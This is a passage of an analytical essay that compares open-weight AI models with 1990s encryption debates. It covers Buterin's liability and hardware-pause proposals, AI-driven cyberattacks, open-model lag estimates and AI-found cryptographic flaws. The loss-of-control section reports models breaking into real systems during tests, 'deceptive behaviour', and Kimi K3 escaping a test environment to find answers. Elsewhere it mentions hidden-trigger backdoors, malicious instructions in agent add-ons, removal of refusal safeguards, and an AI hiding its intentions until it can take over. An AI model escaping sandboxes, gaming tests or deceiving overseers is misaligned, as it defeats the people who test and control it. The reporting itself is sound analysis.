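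The 2023 essay is similarly cautious about relying on many competing AIs to keep one another in check. Buterin draws on his experience with Ethereum, where the leading program's share of the network fell from above 70 per cent to under 45 per cent only because developers worked hard to stop any one program from running most of it. He doubts that such a balance would hold among superintelligent AIs, since the strongest could improve itself and pull ahead. This is a problem for anyone who expects open weights to prevent a monopoly simply by giving everybody a model.

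Buterin made only one proposal for open-source AI in 2023, and it was tentative. He wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research would be more popular than licensing if governments also required developers to open-source the models they could still build. He raised the idea after polling people on three platforms about whether they would rather see a single body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or delay it by ten years for everyone. He asked separately about a company, a government and an international body, and most respondents chose delay in all nine cases.

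The polls were small, and people who answer Buterin's polls probably distrust monopolies to begin with. The proposal would ban the most dangerous systems for everyone and require the rest to be open, so that no licensed group would have something the public lacked. Coin Center would presumably object to the ban, and a believer in free speech might also object to compulsory publication.

### SB 1047 and liability

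By January 2025 Buterin was discussing specific legislation, including SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. It would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt from an existing model), and made careless developers liable for harm. Opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because the thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, probably fell below them.

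Buterin objected instead to the bill's reliance on training cost, which was becoming a poor measure of a model's power. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for $6 million, and the expense of newer models was shifting from training to use. These changes support his argument that open developers had little to fear, but they also mean the bill would have missed some powerful models. He also worried that governments would exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

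Buterin prefers liability because it doesn't depend on guessing which technology will matter. He would start by holding users liable, because they decide what to do with a model and because companies would then have less reason to close their models or spy on customers. But users may be poor or anonymous, so he would also consider liability for the companies that run models as a service and the developers who build them. His general principle is a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, the law can require them to use part of it for the public's purposes.

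That is close to Coin Center's view that developers who cannot control users should not be held responsible for what those users do. But Buterin doesn't rule out liability for developers of open models. He thought the difficulty of applying it to them was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. By the summer of 2026, however, an open-weight Chinese model was nearly level with the leading American models. Buterin had considered this possibility, and said that liability for companies running models would then do little good but also little harm.

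Buterin also suggests making the owners of computers liable if an AI takes them over and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give many organisations a reason to improve their security. It would also be hard on a hospital that can't afford new computers, and he warns against putting liability everywhere.

### The hardware pause and Clipper

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a secure chip into industrial-scale AI hardware, and the hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not keep one company's machines running while stopping another's.

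Buterin doesn't compare this scheme with Clipper, but both put a special chip into the hardware and give official bodies the keys. The two designs differ greatly in what those bodies could do.

| | Clipper | Buterin's hardware pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Two US federal agencies, with half of each key | International bodies, at least one of them without military ties |
| What the keys control | Whether police can decrypt a conversation | Whether AI hardware can run |
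| Effect on individuals | Police can single out one user | Everyone's hardware runs or stops together |
| Consumer devices | Covered, since the chip was for telephones | Exempt |

Under the pause, the key holders can stop people, but they learn nothing about what anyone is computing. Hughes might have tolerated that chokepoint in an emergency, but it is hard to imagine May agreeing to it.

Dividing the keys also has opposite effects in the two schemes. Either agency could have protected a caller from a Clipper wiretap by withholding its half of the key. Under Buterin's plan, a single body could stop AI computing everywhere by withholding its signature. He says that the mere ability to do this would do developers little harm. But a government that could pressure one signatory into withholding its signature would have enormous leverage, and he doesn't say how to prevent this.

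Buterin would exempt laptops and phones so that nobody needs to put spy chips in them. He expects strong resistance to extending the scheme to consumers, because even industrial users would find a weekly signature annoying. He also expects the all-or-nothing design to make military exemptions difficult. If governments must limit AI, he wants them to limit everyone equally, and he criticises export controls because they rest on trusting one side and not the other. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models was a rule of that sort.

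The pause would not stop anyone from publishing weights. A person could keep using a small open model at home, while a company running a large one in a data centre would have to switch it off. Developers would also struggle to train a more powerful successor, whether or not they planned to publish its weights.

### Whether defence can come in time

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's d/acc essay for drawing together ideas that people often think are in tension. The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics argued that defences such as better air filters and safer software might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI arrives in three years and superintelligence three years later, they argued, nobody will finish the defences in time, so governments must also slow down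 the dangerous work.

Buterin's 2023 essay gives examples of people fixing the harm that technology does, such as smog and the damaged ozone layer. These examples are a weak guide to superintelligent AI because people had years to notice each problem and respond. With a superintelligent AI, they might not get a second chance.

Buterin largely concedes the point. His first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence, and he proposed liability and the hardware pause to fill that gap. He says both are stopgaps because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He wants people to use the time they gain to build defences. An AI trying to take over would probably have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, and d/acc has a branch for each. He thinks a year of urgent work could achieve as much as a century of complacency,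 and that AI tools will speed up the work.

This answer is reasonable, but it changes d/acc a good deal. Programmers can build defences without anyone's permission, much as Hughes urged cypherpunks to write code, but a pause needs the cooperation of chip makers and rival governments. The same post warns that the world is becoming less cooperative. A pause also needs preparation, since chips sold before the agreement would not have the lock.

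Nearly two years later, that preparation had made little progress. David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, reports in a December 2026 survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, that the technical tools for verifying a pause in AI training are not ready to deploy. A treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

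### Private AI on a laptop

Buterin has also tried to live by his principles. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he writes that encrypted messaging had only just become normal when people began feeding their whole lives to AI companies' servers (Buterin, 2026). He therefore runs Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on his own laptop. With a high-end Nvidia graphics chip, it produces about 90 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and he finds anything below 50 too slow to be worth using. A larger version of Qwen would not run on that laptop and produced only 18 to 22 tokens a second on two machines with more memory.

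The small model wrote a working game of Snake on its first attempt. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 kilometres, when the real figure is 2,768. When it repeatedly failed at a harder cryptographic programming task, Buterin sent the problem to Claude, which solved it at once. He concludes that a laptop can handle translation and summaries but not much of the work he cares about most. Even a wealthy programmer therefore faces a milder version of the problem Gladstein's dissident faces.

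For harder tasks, Buterin wants ways to use a company's model without the company learning who is asking. One is to send requests through a mixnet, which works on the same principle as the cypherpunks' remailers. Another is to have the local model remove private details before a request is sent. Full encryption of the computation would be better, but he says it is currently so slow that anyone who could afford it for a given model could run that model at home.

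Buterin doesn't think running a model locally is enough to make it safe. He notes that almost no open-weight models are open-source, and that a developer could have trained one to act against its user when it encounters a hidden trigger. He also calls much of the local AI community "completely and utterly cavalier" about security, and cites researchers who found malicious instructions in about 15 per cent of the add-ons they examined for a popular AI agent. His own assistant can read his messages but needs his approval to message anyone else.

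### Governments, companies and open-weight labs

In January 2026 Buterin told cypherpunks that governments and companies are neither reliable enemies nor reliable allies. Cryptopolitan's *Vitalik Buterin calls on cypherpunks to push back against governments* (2026) reports his example of the European Union, which supports open-source software while some of its officials want back doors in encrypted messaging. He thinks institutions try to control whatever they can and to avoid control by others, so he advises cypherpunks to work with them where interests coincide and defend their own interests elsewhere. The 1990s support his view, since software companies helped defeat the export rules for their own reasons.

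Buterin's distrust of anyone who claims to deserve control is strongest in an essay from November, *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). The essay criticises a plan, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which AI companies that care about safety race ahead of the rest. At the critical moment they would pause together, make their AI safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to a cruder demand for national dominance, because in both cases the people racing assume that they are the good guys. He reminds Alexander of a distinction Alexander himself once drew between weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, and those that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, which is similar to the test that d/acc applies to technology.

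In the same essay Buterin expresses sympathy for open-weight labs "in China and elsewhere". EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he does so because public weights could reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people defensive tools. He still wants cryptographic checks and international oversight alongside public weights. Open-weight advocates can fairly cite him as a supporter of public models, provided they mention that he also proposed a way to stop the machines that train them.

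## Where the comparison fails, and the replies

In 1992, PGP let people protect their own mail but did not help them break into anyone else's. A capable AI model can help with both. Open models also differ from encryption software in who can make them, how easily governments can stop them, and whether they stay under their users' control. Advocates of open weights have replies to each of these points, some of them good.

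### Attack and defence

Criminals did use encryption, as May predicted, but mostly to hide crimes they had to commit by other means, whereas an AI model can carry out part of the crime itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to models. Such software works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. One of these tools was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission the month before.

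This is good evidence that open models help attackers, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of resold access, so nobody can tell how much of the rise a ban on open weights would have prevented. The NCSC also saw no new kinds of weakness and thought that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Moonshot took the danger seriously enough to weaken its own product. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

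| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3, perhaps because much of its programming skill carries over to hacking. And an attacker who found the released model too weak could download DeepSeek's instead.

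Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can remove those safeguards. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing them used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much more accessible.

Advocates reply that defenders can use the same models. The UK government tried AI on the systems of nine of its own organisations for a month. For £13,000 in usage fees, the models found weaknesses, including some that traditional scanners can't trace, and the departments fixed all the critical ones. Departments can also buy such a service from a closed provider, so the trial supports AI in defence more than it supports open weights. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, an operating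 system much of the internet runs on, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne also warned of a surge in attacks in the same speech.

Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, borrows the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker needs to get in and avoid detection. A hospital that learns of a flaw may have to find money for the repair and an hour when it can safely switch the system off. Chismon therefore expected attacks to grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. When he wrote in September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and Martin (2026),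 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC had seen one. Chismon's prediction looks right so far, though the record is short and he was speaking only of the near future.

Advocates also say that attackers will get capable models anyway. Lawfare concluded in July that freely available models were already extremely useful for offensive work. As with the Clipper argument, this is a better defense of models that are already public than of the next release. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's hacking tasks as K3, so attackers who already had K3 still stood to gain from the newer model. Moonshot could fairly say that attackers already had DeepSeek's model as well, but DeepSeek can say the same about Moonshot's. If every developer reasons this way, they will all keep publishing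 stronger models, and each will be correct in saying that its own release changed little.

### Independence

Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely by himself, but nobody can train a leading model that way. People who use Kimi K3 depend on a company that had the chips and the staff to train it and then chose to give it away.

They also depend on that company to tell them what they are running. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which calls for a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. None of the 16 supplied one. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate the shortfall. A programmer could read PGP's source code, look for a back door and build the program from scratch. People who download weights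 can run and alter the model, but they can't rebuild it or check what went into it. With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot trained a version with stronger hacking skills and gave the public the version it thought suitable. Users had no part in that decision, though it was probably wise.

Many of these companies are Chinese. Mozilla looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to a range of models, and found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. In *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, Lee (2026) recommends open models because he doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic with people's data, and acknowledges that the most powerful ones come from China. Someone who runs a Chinese model on their own computer doesn't send any data to China, but still depends on a Chinese company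 to release the next version.

For people who can't afford the hardware, Lee also suggests using companies that run open models inside a sealed part of the chip, which is meant to stop even the company from reading a conversation. That would help Gladstein's dissident, who has only a phone, but she would have to trust the company and the chip maker to have built the seal properly, and Diffie had wanted to spare people that sort of trust.

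The best reply is that nobody can recall a downloaded copy. If Moonshot closed, or Beijing ordered it to stop publishing, people who had downloaded K3.1 Pro could keep using it. Customers of closed models lack this protection, as Anthropic's customers learned in June. But the copy falls behind as other models improve, and its owner can catch up only when some company publishes a better model.

Organizations other than companies also develop models. In his introduction to Mozilla's report, Krikorian describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. He also cites a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. These projects are closer to Hughes's idea of people making their own tools than anything Moonshot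 has done. Krikorian values them because their users own them, and he doesn't present them as rivals to the leading models.

The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht wants research that doesn't depend on the big laboratories. *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) quotes him calling open weights "a nice first step" towards this, which would also require separate people, data and computing power. Kelkar also draws a warning from free software, whose founders wanted to free everyone who used a computer but, in his view, mainly freed developers. Similarly, few people outside the cypherpunk movement ever used its software.

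### Enforceability

By the time the US government tried to control encryption, the methods were public and anyone with a home computer could use them. But training a frontier model requires a data centre full of scarce chips, and the company that trains it can be located. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, export controls didn't keep the chips from Moonshot. Even so, officials could name the company and the hardware, whereas they could never have identified the thousands of people who copied PGP.

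Advocates reply that weights spread like any other software once they are out. A government that wants to restrict a dangerous ability therefore has to act before an open model acquires it. Recent estimates suggest that open models acquire new abilities within months of closed ones.

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can complete. For closed models, that length has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of about four months on a broader index of abilities. In August, Scott Alexander put the lag at about six months.

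Mozilla also found that open models' scores on METR's measure were growing faster than closed models' scores, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The projection is too simple to rely on, because the gap tends to widen again whenever a closed developer releases a new model.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price for using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. But DeepSeek more than doubled some of its charges in August. The best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 below.

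These figures cover the cost of using models that are already trained. Training a new frontier model still takes a great deal of computing power, so for now a government can find the few companies able to do it. That gives it a real chance to intervene before a model is released, but very little afterwards. With encryption, the chance to intervene before release had passed by the time the dispute began. Washington also has limited power over Moonshot and DeepSeek, since it can try to keep chips from them but can't order them not to publish.

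### Loss of control

Encryption software may contain mistakes, but it has no goals and won't look for a way around its user's instructions, whereas AI agents sometimes do. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company later admitted it could have reacted sooner. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said some models had shown "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet", according to the UK Defence Journal. Open models do such things too. In August, Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a closed test environment to look up the answers online.

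Most of these models were closed, so the incidents don't show that open ones are more likely to misbehave. But if an open model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can shut down every copy of it the way a company can shut down a closed model.

Alexander takes this danger very seriously but doesn't want a campaign to ban open weights, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Nobody yet knows how to align AI (make it reliably do what people want), so he doesn't think hobbyists are spoiling something the big companies have under control. If the companies did solve the problem, he expects their models would still be about six months ahead of open ones. They could use that time to warn people and prepare defences, and he thinks the defenders would keep the advantage afterwards. He also notes that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier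 laboratory could.

He is more troubled by human misuse, and his argument about it is political. He says people resent preparing for a disaster but demand drastic action as soon as a small one happens, so campaigners should press for action in advance only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He doesn't think it is true of hacking, because if criminals did billions of dollars of damage with open models, the government would then ban the models.

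Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by people outside governments, the median attack killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he thinks a small attack would provoke a ban before a huge attack was possible. But he admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might not be a small attempt in time.

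Alexander doesn't expect open weights to last. But he thinks their supporters are too numerous and too convinced to defeat in advance, and that they "have a point", because owning one's AI could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". This sentiment is similar to Hughes's, though Alexander doesn't mention the cypherpunks.

This argument depends heavily on the six months of warning, and the measured lag is closer to four. In practice the companies may have longer, because they test models before releasing them. The ban he expects after a first disaster is harder to rely on. It would stop developers from publishing the next model, but the model that caused the disaster would still be on thousands of computers. His argument works only if that model is not very dangerous, which is plausible for hacking, since people can repair software, but much less plausible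 for disease.

### AI and the mathematics of encryption

In December 2026, AI began to undermine cryptography, the cypherpunks' own technology. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The next day Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

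VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the laboratories had been discussing the problem privately with the government since the summer. They hadn't cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did pause. The New York Times had already reported an NSA request to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with it. Faisal adds that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of the algorithm behind the original PGP.

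The NSA was thus trying to limit cryptography research, as it had in earlier decades, but with a different aim. In the 1990s it wanted the public to use encryption it could break, whereas in 2026 it was urging the operators of the most sensitive American networks to adopt stronger encryption at once.

The cypherpunks' calculation about key lengths still holds, but it never covered mathematical shortcuts. Public-key encryption relies on problems that seem too hard to solve, mainly because able mathematicians have tried and failed. AI allows many more attempts. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected a system in use.

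The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), saw good news in this. The world is already replacing its public-key algorithms, so people can find out now which new ones deserve confidence, unless AI defeats every hard mathematical problem those algorithms might rely on. Green also explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys.

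Nobody outside a small group can do that with the December findings. The companies have good reason to withhold them, since a published method would help attackers before defenders had replaced the old algorithms. But Diffie and the cypherpunks wanted people to rely on published mathematics rather than institutions. For now the public has to take the word of two companies and their governments about which mathematics is still safe.

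The episode also bears on Alexander's warning time. Closed models found the weaknesses first, and the companies told the government months before the public heard. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to new encryption by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than before. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. If an open model becomes equally skilled, its users will be able to remove any such safeguards. That model would arrive around the turn of the year, before the companies have finished moving, if it lags the closed models by four to six months, counted from the summer, when the private talks with the government began. It would arrive later if the lag is counted from the closed models' release.

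The newer US standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology chose these "post-quantum" methods to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had also published a theoretical quantum attack on such methods that week, but Whitehouse said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the discovery about current algorithms. He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and most people will get it through automatic updates. People can therefore still follow the cypherpunks' practical advice and encrypt their messages with methods that nobody is known to have broken. But if an eavesdropper has already recorded a message encrypted under an old standard, a new one can't protect it.
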